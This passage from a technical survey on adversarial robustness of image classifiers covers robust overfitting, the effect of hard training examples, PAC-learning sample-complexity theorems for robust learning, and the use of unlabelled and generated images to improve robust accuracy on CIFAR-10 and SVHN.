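and repeated the subset experiments. With ε = 0.1, a blank pixel that the adversary raises to 0.1 still produces zero in both channels. An inked pixel lowered from 1 to 0.9 still produces 0.8 in the first channel, so the protection is complete for the background but only partial for the strokes.

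Adding the thresholding layer significantly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy on MNIST. At a radius of 0.1, standard training with the layer came close to the best robustness then known. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the failed attempt by Mądry and colleagues, whose MNIST networks faced a radius of 0.3. However, Schmidt and colleagues tested only with PGD, which can miss adversarial examples when a network uses thresholds, so the networks may be less robust than these results suggest.

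The original network could have learned the same thresholds, as the networks of 2017 did, and fixing the first layer only reduces the network's capacity. The modified network must therefore need fewer examples because the fixed layer builds in knowledge of the data that the network would otherwise have had to learn from them.

On CIFAR-10 the thresholding layer made no significant difference. This fits the model, because the brightness values of photographs are spread over the whole range and an adversary can push many of them across any threshold. The most successful remedy on MNIST therefore doesn't show how to make classifiers robust on photographs.

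### Robust overfitting

Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) presented the strongest challenge to this explanation of the 50-point gap in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a wide ResNet and measured robust test error throughout 200 passes over the data. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at pass 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while robust training error kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

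| Dataset | Radius | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published network and are very noisy. On CIFAR-10, standard test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so someone tracking only the error on unattacked images would have seen no reason to stop training.

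Stopping training early recovers the loss. Rice and colleagues showed that 1,000 held-out training images are enough to choose the stopping point without looking at the test set. With a smaller ResNet, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the point that turned out best on the test set. With early stopping, the plain PGD method of 2017 also matched TRADES, which people had regarded as a substantial advance. Its robust error was 42.3%, against a reported 43.4% for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. When training used only the original images, no other remedy they tried, including weight penalties and two kinds of image augmentation, beat early stopping.

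The 47% understates the robust accuracy possible with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which reaches nearly 57% if training stops early enough. The subset experiments may have the same problem. Schmidt and colleagues selected the best result over radii and network sizes but don't mention stopping times, so their curves may overstate how much data robustness requires.

Still, early stopping leaves most of the problem in place. The best network misclassifies 43.2% of attacked test images, about three times its error rate on unattacked ones. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained networks to match the predicted probabilities of an already robust "teacher" network on attacked images. With one teacher, robust test accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points from its peak, and the final gap between robust training and test accuracy was 53 points. With another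 teacher, robust test accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, but the final gap was still 28 points. About half of the 25-point reduction in the gap came from higher robust test accuracy, and the rest came from a looser fit to the training images.

The late rise in error may be a symptom of too little data. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images from another source, robust test error fluctuated but no longer climbed steeply, and its lowest value fell from 46.7% to 40.2%. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) report in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* that a large supply of artificially generated images eliminates robust overfitting. The 2020 result therefore corrects how much of the gap can be attributed to missing data, but it doesn't offer another explanation for the whole gap.

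### Images that a network can only memorize

More recent work examines which training images cause the late rise. The size of the rise depends on the adversary. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks overfit badly at a radius of 8/255 and much less at 2/255, so an explanation has to involve images that become harder to learn as the radius grows.

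In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Standard training on the 10,000 hardest images gave a test accuracy of 77.6%, close to the 78.5% from the 10,000 easiest. Robust training on the easiest 10,000 gave a robust accuracy of 39.6%, but on the hardest 10,000 it gave only 8.7%, which is worse than guessing among the ten classes.

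Removing the hardest 10,000 of the 50,000 training images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, while removing the easiest 10,000 lowered it to 49.7%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a network fits the hard images under attack only by memorizing their labels, and that this harms robustness on new images. The benefit of removal is small and inconsistent. When they removed 10% of the images, robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points under a strong adaptive attack but fell by 0.3 points under PGD, and at a radius of 2/255 it fell under both. The result does show that n is a crude measure of how much data a robust learner has, since training on 40,000 selected images can give higher robust accuracy than training on all 50,000.

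Lee and Chung attribute the difficulty to the network as well as the images. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds, and looked for training images that all 60 misclassified at the point in training when each was most robust. They found 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small network, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a wide 34-layer ResNet. A larger network can therefore learn most of the images that the smaller ones cannot, so most of those images are not mislabelled or impossible to learn. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a training set's learnable images with unlearnable ones, overfitting got worse.

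They also proved that a handful of such images can be enough to harm robustness on ordinary examples, in a two-layer network built so that it can't detect the feature that identifies those images. Without them, robust training drives the robust error on ordinary examples towards zero. With them, the network fits random noise in the images it can't otherwise classify, and an adversary can exploit that noise to push the error on ordinary examples to about one half.

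If this mechanism dominated in practice, larger networks should overfit much less, because there are fewer images they can't learn. The width experiments of Rice and colleagues support this only weakly. Doubling the width of their ResNet lowered the best robust test error on CIFAR-10 from 43.2% to 41.8%, but the rise in that error late in training shrank only from 8.2 points to 7.0.

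## Whether robustness always costs more samples

In the Gaussian model, the distribution of the data is fixed and the learner can use any classifier. Schmidt and colleagues ended their paper by asking about the reverse case, in which the class of classifiers is fixed and the data may follow any distribution. About d examples are enough to learn a linear classifier in d dimensions, and they asked whether that number is still enough when an adversary perturbs the test inputs. Eight years later, theorists settled the question for classes in general, finding that robustness increases the worst-case number of examples by at most a constant factor.

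### PAC learning and the VC dimension

Schmidt and colleagues posed their question in the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives n labelled examples from an unknown distribution and must, with high probability, return a classifier whose error is at most α above that of the best classifier in a given class. The same n must be enough for every distribution. A problem is realizable if some classifier in the class makes no errors, and agnostic if this is not assumed.

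The number of examples needed depends on v, the VC dimension from the memorization bounds, which is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. Threshold classifiers label every number above some cut-off + and every other number −. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points + and the right one −, so v = 1. Intervals, with + inside and − outside, can label two points in all four ways but can't produce +, −, + on three points, so v = 2. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, v = d + 1.

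Learning a cut-off takes few examples. After n examples, the right cut-off must lie between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one, and on average that gap contains at most about 2/n of the population. About 200 examples are therefore enough for an average error of 1%, whatever the distribution. For a general class, the number of examples needed is of order v/α in the realizable case and v/α² in the agnostic case. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) reviews the classical upper and lower bounds, both linear in v.

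The robust version of the problem replaces error with robust error, so a problem is realizable if some classifier in the class has no robust error. For cut-offs, the adversary does not change the number of samples needed. The worst attack moves every − example up by ε and every + example down by ε, and the learner can shift its training examples in the same way and then solve the ordinary problem.

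### Linear classifiers need no extra samples

This shortcut fails in higher dimensions, where the worst perturbation depends on weights the learner doesn't know yet. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, instead replaced each classifier with a corrupted version that gives the usual answer wherever the classifier is constant on the whole ball around the input. Everywhere else, it outputs a special symbol that counts as wrong for both labels. Learning the original class against an adversary is then the same problem as learning the corrupted class without one.

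The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled points on which the corrupted classifiers can make every possible pattern of errors. It limits the number of examples that robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) needs. RERM, the idealized form of robust training, picks the classifier in the class with the lowest robust error on the training set.

For linear classifiers, the adversarial VC dimension is d + 1, the same as the ordinary one, for every ℓp ball with p ≥ 1, including ℓ∞ boxes and ℓ2 balls. We can see why by scaling the weights so that the score w·x + b measures distance to the boundary in the adversary's norm, and counting each example's distance as positive if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong. The classifier withstands the attack on an example exactly when this signed distance exceeds ε.

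The signed distances are linear in w and b, which together contain d + 1 numbers, so the possible lists of distances for N examples lie in a subspace of at most d + 1 dimensions. If N is larger than d + 1, some non-zero vector u is perpendicular to this subspace, and its sign can be chosen so that its entries sum to zero or more. Suppose a classifier withstood the attack wherever u is positive and failed wherever u is negative. If we multiplied each entry of u by the corresponding distance minus ε, the products would then have a positive sum. But the distances contribute zero to this sum, which leaves −ε times the sum of u's entries, and that isn't positive. This pattern of errors is therefore impossible, so no set of more than d + 1 examples allows every pattern.

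Other classes can behave differently. Cullina and colleagues consider points with whole-number coordinates and classifiers that label exactly one point + and all others −. No classifier labels two points +, so v = 1. Suppose an ℓ∞ adversary can change each coordinate by up to 1, and two examples labelled − are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Point labelled + | Fooled on (−1, 1)? | Fooled on (1, −1)? |
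|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | yes |
| (1, 0) | no | yes |
| (0, 1) | yes | no |
| (1, 1) | no | no |

All four patterns of errors occur, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. In d dimensions, the same construction gives an adversarial VC dimension of at least d, while v stays at 1. This weakens the guarantee for RERM, although a different learner might still need only a few examples.

### A dimension dependence in norm-based bounds

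Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, found an increase in sample complexity from robust training that the VC dimension doesn't capture. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels. To compute it, one attaches a random sign to each training example, finds the classifier whose scores agree best with the signs, and averages that agreement over many draws of the signs. If the result is small, training and test error are close for every classifier in the class at once, a guarantee known as uniform convergence.

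For linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓp norm of at most W, Yin and colleagues proved that an ℓ∞ adversary increases the Rademacher complexity by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,W\,d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n},$$

and that the total is at least a constant fraction of this term. The adversary lowers every example's margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁. The n random signs add up to about √n in magnitude, so this shift contributes about ε‖w‖₁/√n per example, and ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W·d^(1−1/p). With p = 2, keeping the term constant takes a number of examples proportional to ε²d. With p = 1, the dimension drops out. In experiments with linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images, a penalty on the ℓ1 norm reduced the robust generalization gap, as this result suggests.

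Yin and colleagues object that Cullina's result doesn't explain why robust generalization is so poor in practice. The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Even without an adversary, the VC dimension of linear classifiers is already d + 1, so it has little room to grow. Norm-based bounds for standard learning can avoid explicit dependence on d, and the adversary removes this advantage.

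For neural networks, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity that contains a term of order ε√(d/n), whereas a known upper bound for standard learning depends only logarithmically on dimension. The comparison is imperfect because the standard bound also assumes a limit on a second norm of the weights. Yin and colleagues also proved an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer by replacing the worst-case loss with an overestimate that is easier to compute. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that bounds on such a surrogate loss can't bound the robust generalization gap.

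A high Rademacher complexity also doesn't determine how many samples robust learning needs. It means the class contains classifiers that generalize badly, but a good learner might avoid them.

### RERM can fail at VC dimension 1

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that for some classes of finite VC dimension, no number of samples guarantees robust learning by a proper learner, meaning one that must return a classifier from the class. Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) is one such learner.

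One such class uses 3n inputs whose perturbation balls don't overlap. For every choice of n of these balls, the class contains one classifier that labels a single point in each chosen ball − and everything else +. No two classifiers label the same point −, so the VC dimension is 1. Labelling two points in all four ways would require one classifier that labels both − and another that labels only the first −.

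Suppose every example is labelled +, and the examples are spread evenly over the centres of the 2n balls in which one particular classifier has no flaw. That classifier has no robust error. A proper learner's n training examples come from at most n of these balls, and any classifier it returns has flaws in n balls. The learner can choose a classifier with no flaws in the balls it has seen, but at least half of the unseen balls belong to the distribution, and the training data don't show which ones. On average, at least n/2 of the flaws therefore fall within the distribution's 2n balls, which makes the average robust error at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues combined such constructions for every n to obtain a single class with v = 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it gets.

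The classifier that labels everything + would solve the problem for any given n, but it isn't in the class. A majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class also labels everything +, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point. A learner that may output a classifier outside the class is called improper.

Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can succeed for every class with finite v. Their algorithm runs RERM on many small subsets of the training data and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which adds them one at a time and concentrates on the perturbed points where the vote is still weak. In the realizable case it needs about v·v*/α examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here v* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers that can give every possible combination of answers as the input varies. For linear classifiers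 v* is of the same order as v, but in general it can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. With v = 10, the bound could be of order 20,000/α, compared with 10/α for standard learning.

Robustness can also make learning easier. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only a constant classifier can be robust. When such a classifier has no robust error, one example is enough to learn the right label, even if the class contains every possible function and standard learning is impossible.

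### The 2026 theorems

It was unclear for seven years whether the exponential factor was necessary. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed it in August of that year. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved the same result independently in September by a different method. If some classifier in the class has no robust error, then

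$$n=O\!\left(\frac{v+\log(1/\beta)}{\alpha}\right)$$

examples are enough for a robust error of at most α, where β is the permitted probability of failure. In the agnostic case, Hanneke and Shaeiri need order (v + log(1/β))/α² examples, while Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. Both papers consider two-class problems and allow any rule that assigns a set of permitted perturbations to each input. Neither the input dimension nor the size of these sets appears in the bounds.

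No one can improve these bounds by more than a constant factor for all adversaries at once, because one possible adversary cannot change anything. Learning against that adversary is ordinary PAC learning, which has known lower bounds of the same order.

Both algorithms use bagging, an old technique that trains many classifiers on random subsamples and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri include each training example in a subsample with probability one half and run RERM on the result. The exact version of their algorithm runs RERM on all 2^n subsets. Montasser draws examples with replacement from an initial stretch of the training data whose length is random.

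Voting helps because the adversary has to fool most of the classifiers with the same perturbation. Each RERM classifier may have a weak point in nearly every ball, as in the 2019 construction. If these weak points are in different places, no single perturbation defeats the majority.

### The leave-one-out argument

In their short proof for the realizable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri remove one training example, form the vote from the remaining n − 1, and check whether an adversary can fool the vote on the removed example. They repeat this for every example and let q be the number of times the adversary succeeds. They show that q is at most 60v, whatever n is. A removed example is statistically no different from a new one, so the expected robust error is at most about 60v/n.

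Suppose, for contradiction, that v = 1 and q = 60. For each of the 60 examples, fix one perturbed input at which the vote without that example is wrong.

1. Half of all subsets leave out a given example, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets are wrong at its perturbed input. At least a quarter of all the classifiers are therefore wrong there.
2. On average, then, a classifier is wrong at 15 or more of the 60 perturbed inputs. Since none can be wrong at more than 60, at least one in 16 must be wrong at 12 or more.
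3. A class with v = 1 can produce at most 61 different patterns of right and wrong answers on 60 inputs. Some pattern with at least 12 errors must therefore come from at least one in 16 × 61 = 976 of the subsets.
4. RERM is correct on the whole ball around every example it was trained on. A subset that produces this pattern must therefore leave out all the examples on which the pattern has errors. At most one subset in 2^12 = 4,096 leaves out 12 given examples, which is too few.

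For general v, a result known as Sauer's lemma limits the number of patterns to (eq/v)^v once q exceeds v. The same steps then give

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^{v}.$$

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails once q reaches 60v. The proof relies only on RERM being correct throughout the perturbation sets around its own training examples, which holds because the problem is realizable. It therefore applies to perturbation sets of any shape or size.

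This bounds the expected error. To get a high-probability guarantee, Hanneke and Shaeiri form such votes from prefixes of the data of many different lengths and take their majority. In the agnostic case, RERM can be wrong on its own training examples, so they average the scores and use held-out examples to choose the share of votes needed to predict +.

For some classes, the learner can be proper, meaning that it always outputs a classifier from the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper learner succeeds if there is a fixed k such that, for any collection of classifiers, some classifier in the class agrees with the majority wherever less than a 1/k share of the collection disagrees with that majority. The number of examples then grows by a factor of about k·log k.

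### The number of training runs

Training on all 2^n subsets is impossible in practice, but it is enough to train on about v* randomly chosen subsets, plus a number that depends on the failure probability. The vote has to be accurate at every input the adversary might choose, and v* determines how many classifiers this takes. The 2019 algorithm by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro needed on the order of n^v sequential runs of RERM, whereas the runs in bagging can all be done in parallel.

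Montasser also proved that this number of runs cannot be reduced in general. For every v, he constructed classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any learner that calls RERM fewer than v* times can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, regardless of how many training examples it has. For v = 10, 2,046 runs can therefore be too few. Montasser notes that in standard learning, a majority vote over three runs gives the optimal order of sample complexity for every v.

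In these classes, after fewer than v* calls, there are always two inputs with opposite correct labels that none of the returned classifiers distinguishes. However the learner combines these classifiers, it can't tell which input should get which label. The adversary can use whichever of the two fits the true label, so the learner is wrong about half the time. More training examples don't help, because almost all test inputs come from parts of the input space that the training data doesn't cover.

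For many natural classes v* is much smaller, and for networks whose units switch between two values it is polynomial in v. But the theorems don't yet offer a practical method for image classifiers. If a class of networks can memorize any labelling of the training images, v/α exceeds the number of images and the bound provides no guarantee. The same is true of the corresponding bound for standard learning, although networks generalize well in that setting.

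The results raise the possibility that part of the robust generalization gap comes from returning a single network rather than from a lack of data. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging robustly trained networks would reduce robust overfitting.

### Why the Gaussian gap remains

The 2026 theorems are consistent with the √d gap in the Gaussian model, because a worst-case bound compares the hardest distribution for standard learning with the hardest one for robust learning, and the two can differ. The table shows the orders of magnitude for linear classifiers with d = 10,000 and a fixed radius and target error.

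| | Standard learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest distribution | d, or 10,000 | d, or 10,000 |
| Gaussian model | 1 | √d, or 100 |

The Gaussian model is far from the worst case for both standard and robust learning, but farther for standard learning. Its lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, so bagging can't eliminate the gap. Montasser and colleagues noted in 2019 that learning under a specific distribution is harder to characterize in general, because even the usual link between uniform convergence and learnability no longer holds.

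If some linear classifier has no robust error, about d/α examples are enough for robust learning even in the worst case, so for a fixed α the gap between robust and standard sample complexity is at most a factor of order d. The separated distributions of Bhattacharjee and colleagues reach this limit.

The two worst-case numbers are equal, so robustness doesn't always require more data. Their equality doesn't show whether CIFAR-10 has enough images for robust training, because photographs follow one particular distribution.

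### Computation as a rival explanation

The bagging theorems give the number of calls to RERM but not the time each call takes. Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn argued in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) that time may be the real obstacle. They first proved that, for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm allowed exponential time can find one from relatively few examples. They then constructed a two-class task with the following properties.

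- A simple linear classifier separates the unperturbed classes, and an efficient algorithm can learn it.
- A classifier that withstands large perturbations exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to find it.
- No efficient statistical query algorithm can learn a classifier that withstands even small perturbations.

A statistical query algorithm learns from averages over the population, such as the average product of one pixel and the label, rather than from individual examples. It receives each average with limited precision. Many standard learning methods work this way or nearly so, including gradient descent, since a gradient is an average over examples. In the constructed task, such averages contain almost no information about the features a robust classifier needs. The linear classifier relies on a signal so weak that a small perturbation erases it.

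The restriction to statistical queries matters because some efficient algorithms don't satisfy it. For example, when the labels have no noise, Gaussian elimination can learn which input bits determine a parity (whether their sum is odd or even), a problem that is intractable for statistical query algorithms.

In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), Akshay Degwekar, Preetum Nakkiran and Vinod Vaikuntanathan ruled out efficient robust learning for some tasks, using assumptions like those behind modern cryptography. In some of these tasks, robust classifiers exist but none runs efficiently. In others, an efficient robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one. They also proved a converse, that any task of this kind yields a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert and is a basic ingredient of cryptography.

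These constructions hide the robust features much as a cipher hides a message, and nobody has shown that robust features are hidden this way in photographs. Robust training can fit CIFAR-10, but that doesn't refute the explanation, because a network could also memorize the training examples in a computationally hard task and still fail on new ones. In the constructed tasks, no feasible number of additional examples would help an efficient learner. But the additional images that Rice and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 lowered robust test error, so at least part of the gap on photographs comes from a shortage of data.

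## Unlabelled and generated data as a remedy

A shortage of examples seems to limit robust training on photographs, but labelling more by hand is expensive. In 2019 four research groups independently showed that unlabelled examples can provide most of the benefit of extra labelled ones, and later researchers got further gains from generated images.

### Why labels are not the bottleneck

An answer is robust only if it is correct on the original input and stable throughout the box around it, the distinction that Wu and colleagues used in their study of width. Therefore

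$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\Pr[f(x)\neq y]\;+\;\Pr[f(x')\neq f(x)\text{ for some }x'\text{ in the box}].$$

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) based their case for unlabelled data on splitting robust error into two terms. The first is the standard error, which requires labels to reduce. The second, the instability, only compares the classifier's answers with each other, so researchers can measure and reduce it on unlabelled photographs.

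Instability is usually larger than standard error. In the widest network that Wu and colleagues trained with the plain min-max objective, instability was 38.4% and standard error was 14.4%.

In the theorem that Zhai and colleagues derive from the split, instability is an average over the whole population, so the theorem doesn't give the number of unlabelled examples needed. Deriving that number requires assumptions about the data.

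### Self-training in the Gaussian model

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, returned to the Gaussian model, in which robust learning takes about √d times as many labelled examples as standard learning. They set the noise to σ = (n₀d)^(1/4), which makes n₀ labelled examples just enough for a mediocre standard classifier, with an error of at most one third. Their method is self-training, one of the oldest ways to use unlabelled data:

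1. Average yx over the n₀ labelled examples and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier.
2. Let this classifier label m further inputs. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Average the m inputs, each multiplied by its pseudo-label, to get the weights of the final classifier.

When d is large enough compared with n₀, the final classifier has an expected robust error of at most 0.1% once

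$$m\;\ge\;288\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}.$$

If all the labels were genuine, 4n₀ε²√(d/n₀) examples would be enough, and the 2018 lower bound shows that this number can't be reduced by much more than a logarithmic factor. Robust learning therefore still needs the extra inputs, but only n₀ examples need labels.

Self-training works despite wrong pseudo-labels because each one only cancels a right one. An input with the right pseudo-label adds the class centre θ to the average, and an input with the wrong one adds −θ. If a share q < 1/2 of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the average is about (1 − 2q)θ plus noise. The wrong labels therefore shorten the vector but don't change its direction, and a linear classifier's answers depend only on the direction. The noise shrinks as m grows, so a large enough m makes up for the shorter vector.

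Suppose d = 10,000, n₀ = 25 and ε = 0.5, which makes σ about 22, and let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1. The classifier trained on 25 labelled examples misclassifies about 16% of unperturbed inputs and 79% of attacked ones. If it labels 2,000 new inputs, about 330 of the pseudo-labels are wrong. Averaging them anyway gives a robust error of about 4.5%, compared with 2.4% for 2,000 correctly labelled examples. (The guarantee of 0.1% doesn't apply at this size, since even the true centre would give a robust error of 1.3%.)

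At this rate of wrong labels, replacing one labelled input takes slightly more than two unlabelled ones. The theorem's constant is much more pessimistic, 288 against 4, mainly because the proof shows only that 1 − 2q is at least one sixth.

Self-training needs more unlabelled data when some of it is irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues considered a case in which only some of the unlabelled inputs come from the two classes and the rest are pure noise. If half the inputs are relevant, self-training needs twice as many relevant inputs as it would if all were relevant, and so four times as many inputs in total.

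Two of the other groups proved similar results for the same model. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues showed in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) that one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled examples give a robust error of at most 1%. This matches the 2018 upper bound for labelled data up to a constant. Zhai and colleagues used a different method that takes on the order of d unlabelled examples. It finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is close to the line through the two class centres. A single labelled example then determines which end of the line is +1.

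### Half a million extra photographs

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the large collection of small web images from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Because most of the collection falls outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten. They removed any image close to one in the test set. They then used a standard-trained network to pseudo-label the 500,000 images, and trained a second network robustly on these and the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using the TRADES objective.

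| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 50,000 labelled images | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| The same plus 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Standard training on all 550,000 images | 96.4% | 0% |

The last row shows that the extra images do not help against an attack unless the network also trains robustly on them. Two popular kinds of augmentation, which alter existing training images, brought essentially no gain in robustness, so the variety of the new images seems to matter.

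The size of the gain varies with the attack. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging attack on each network, a version of PGD. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the two robust networks had nearly the same accuracy, 64.9% with the extra images and 65.0% without. Carmon and colleagues also measured robustness without using an attack, by training networks for which one can prove that no perturbation within a given radius changes the answer. The extra images raised the share of test images with a correct and provably stable answer at a radius of 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

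A filter that had learned from labelled data which pictures resemble CIFAR-10 selected these 500,000 images, so they aren't a random sample of unlabelled photographs. SVHN allows a cleaner test of the labels' value, because its 531,000 extra digits come with labels that one can hide. At a radius of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the 73,000 core training images, 86.0% with the extra digits and pseudo-labels, and 86.4% with the extra digits and their true labels. The true labels therefore accounted for 0.4 points of the 11.1-point gain.

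### How wrong the labels may be

Uesato and colleagues hid the labels of 32,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept the labels of 4,000 others. Robust training on the labelled images alone gave a robust accuracy of 32.5%. Adding the unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when all the true labels were used. The unlabelled images therefore provided 21.6 of the 23.0 percentage points gained with full labels.

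They then deliberately worsened the pseudo-labels by training the labelling network on fewer images. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. With 48% wrong, it was still 6.3 points higher than with the few labelled images alone. In standard training, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every point of label error. The split of robust error into two terms suggests that robust training tolerates wrong labels better because a wrongly labelled image still helps the network learn to give one answer throughout a box.

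Zhai and colleagues gained much less in a similar experiment. With 10,000 labelled images, adding the other 40,000 without labels raised robust accuracy from 37.5% to 42.5%, compared with 50.0% when all the images were labelled. They used the network's own current predictions as labels during robust training, whereas Uesato and colleagues got their best results by including fixed pseudo-labels from a separate, more accurate standard-trained network. Without the fixed labels, Uesato and colleagues' method did clearly worse on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, so the quality of pseudo-labels matters even though they may often be wrong.

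Uesato and colleagues had less success than Carmon and colleagues with the Tiny Images collection. Under the strongest attack they tried, TRADES without extra data had a robust accuracy of 52.6%. A network of the same size reached 53.4% with 200,000 extra images but 49.0% with 500,000. They attribute the drop to the many irrelevant pictures in the larger set. Their filter ranked images by the confidence of an ordinary ten-class network, which could not reject pictures outside those classes. Carmon and colleagues' filter had an eleventh class, which may explain much of the difference.

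The gain from the 200,000 images also depended on the attack, and was 5.1 points instead of 0.8 under a weaker one. Uesato and colleagues found that the networks now had low robust accuracy even on their training images. With 106 layers instead of 34, training on the same data gave a robust accuracy of 56.3%.

### Generated images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures, and many fields have no comparable stock of relevant data. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the extra photographs with images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. The model was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used a classifier with standard training to assign pseudo-labels to the generated images,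 then trained a robust network on a mixture of original and generated images.

With a large WideResNet and a radius of 8/255, one million generated images raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 63.6%. Using 100 million images and training longer raised it to 66.1%, slightly above the 65.9% that the same design had achieved with additional real photographs.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues repeated the approach with a better diffusion model that can generate an image of a requested class, so the requested class serves as the label. Using 50 million generated images, they reached a robust accuracy of 70.7% and a standard accuracy of 93.3%. They also trained a smaller network on different numbers of images, keeping the length of training fixed.

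| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best stopping point | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The first 500,000 images add 8.4 points and remove robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy late in training. The next 49.5 million add only 1.8 points, partly because training covers about 20 million images, counting repeats, so most of the largest set is never used. That can't explain the small gain between 500,000 and 5 million, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. The rise from 64.5% to 70.7% came from a larger network, larger batches and training five times as long.

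Better images also help. When Wang and colleagues generated a million images with 5 denoising steps, the images had clearly worse statistics and robust accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 63.4% for 20 steps. However, standard quality scores predict robust accuracy imperfectly. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, images from StyleGAN2, a different kind of generator, scored better than those from the diffusion model but gave a robust accuracy 2.6 percentage points lower. The StyleGAN2 images were slightly too close to the training set.

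### How a copy of the training set can help

Surprisingly, generated images help even though the generator was trained only on the same 50,000 photographs. Gowal and colleagues argue that the new images help because they complement the originals. They mixed generated, training and test images and found each generated image's nearest neighbour, using the features of an image-recognition network. For the diffusion model, the neighbour was a training image 29% of the time, a test image 29% of the time, and another generated image otherwise. The generated images therefore lie about as close to unseen photographs as to the ones the generator was trained on. For a common augmentation method that blends pairs of training images, the neighbour was a training image 90% of the time.

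They also proved that even an inaccurate generator is enough for a classifier with unlimited capacity, provided that it can produce every realistic image with non-zero probability, that the pseudo-labels of realistic images are right, and that it doesn't produce images that fool the labelling network. A classifier with limited capacity also needs the generator to produce images with the right frequencies. As a crude test, they fitted one Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled from it. The samples were coloured blurs, but adding them to the training data still improved robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

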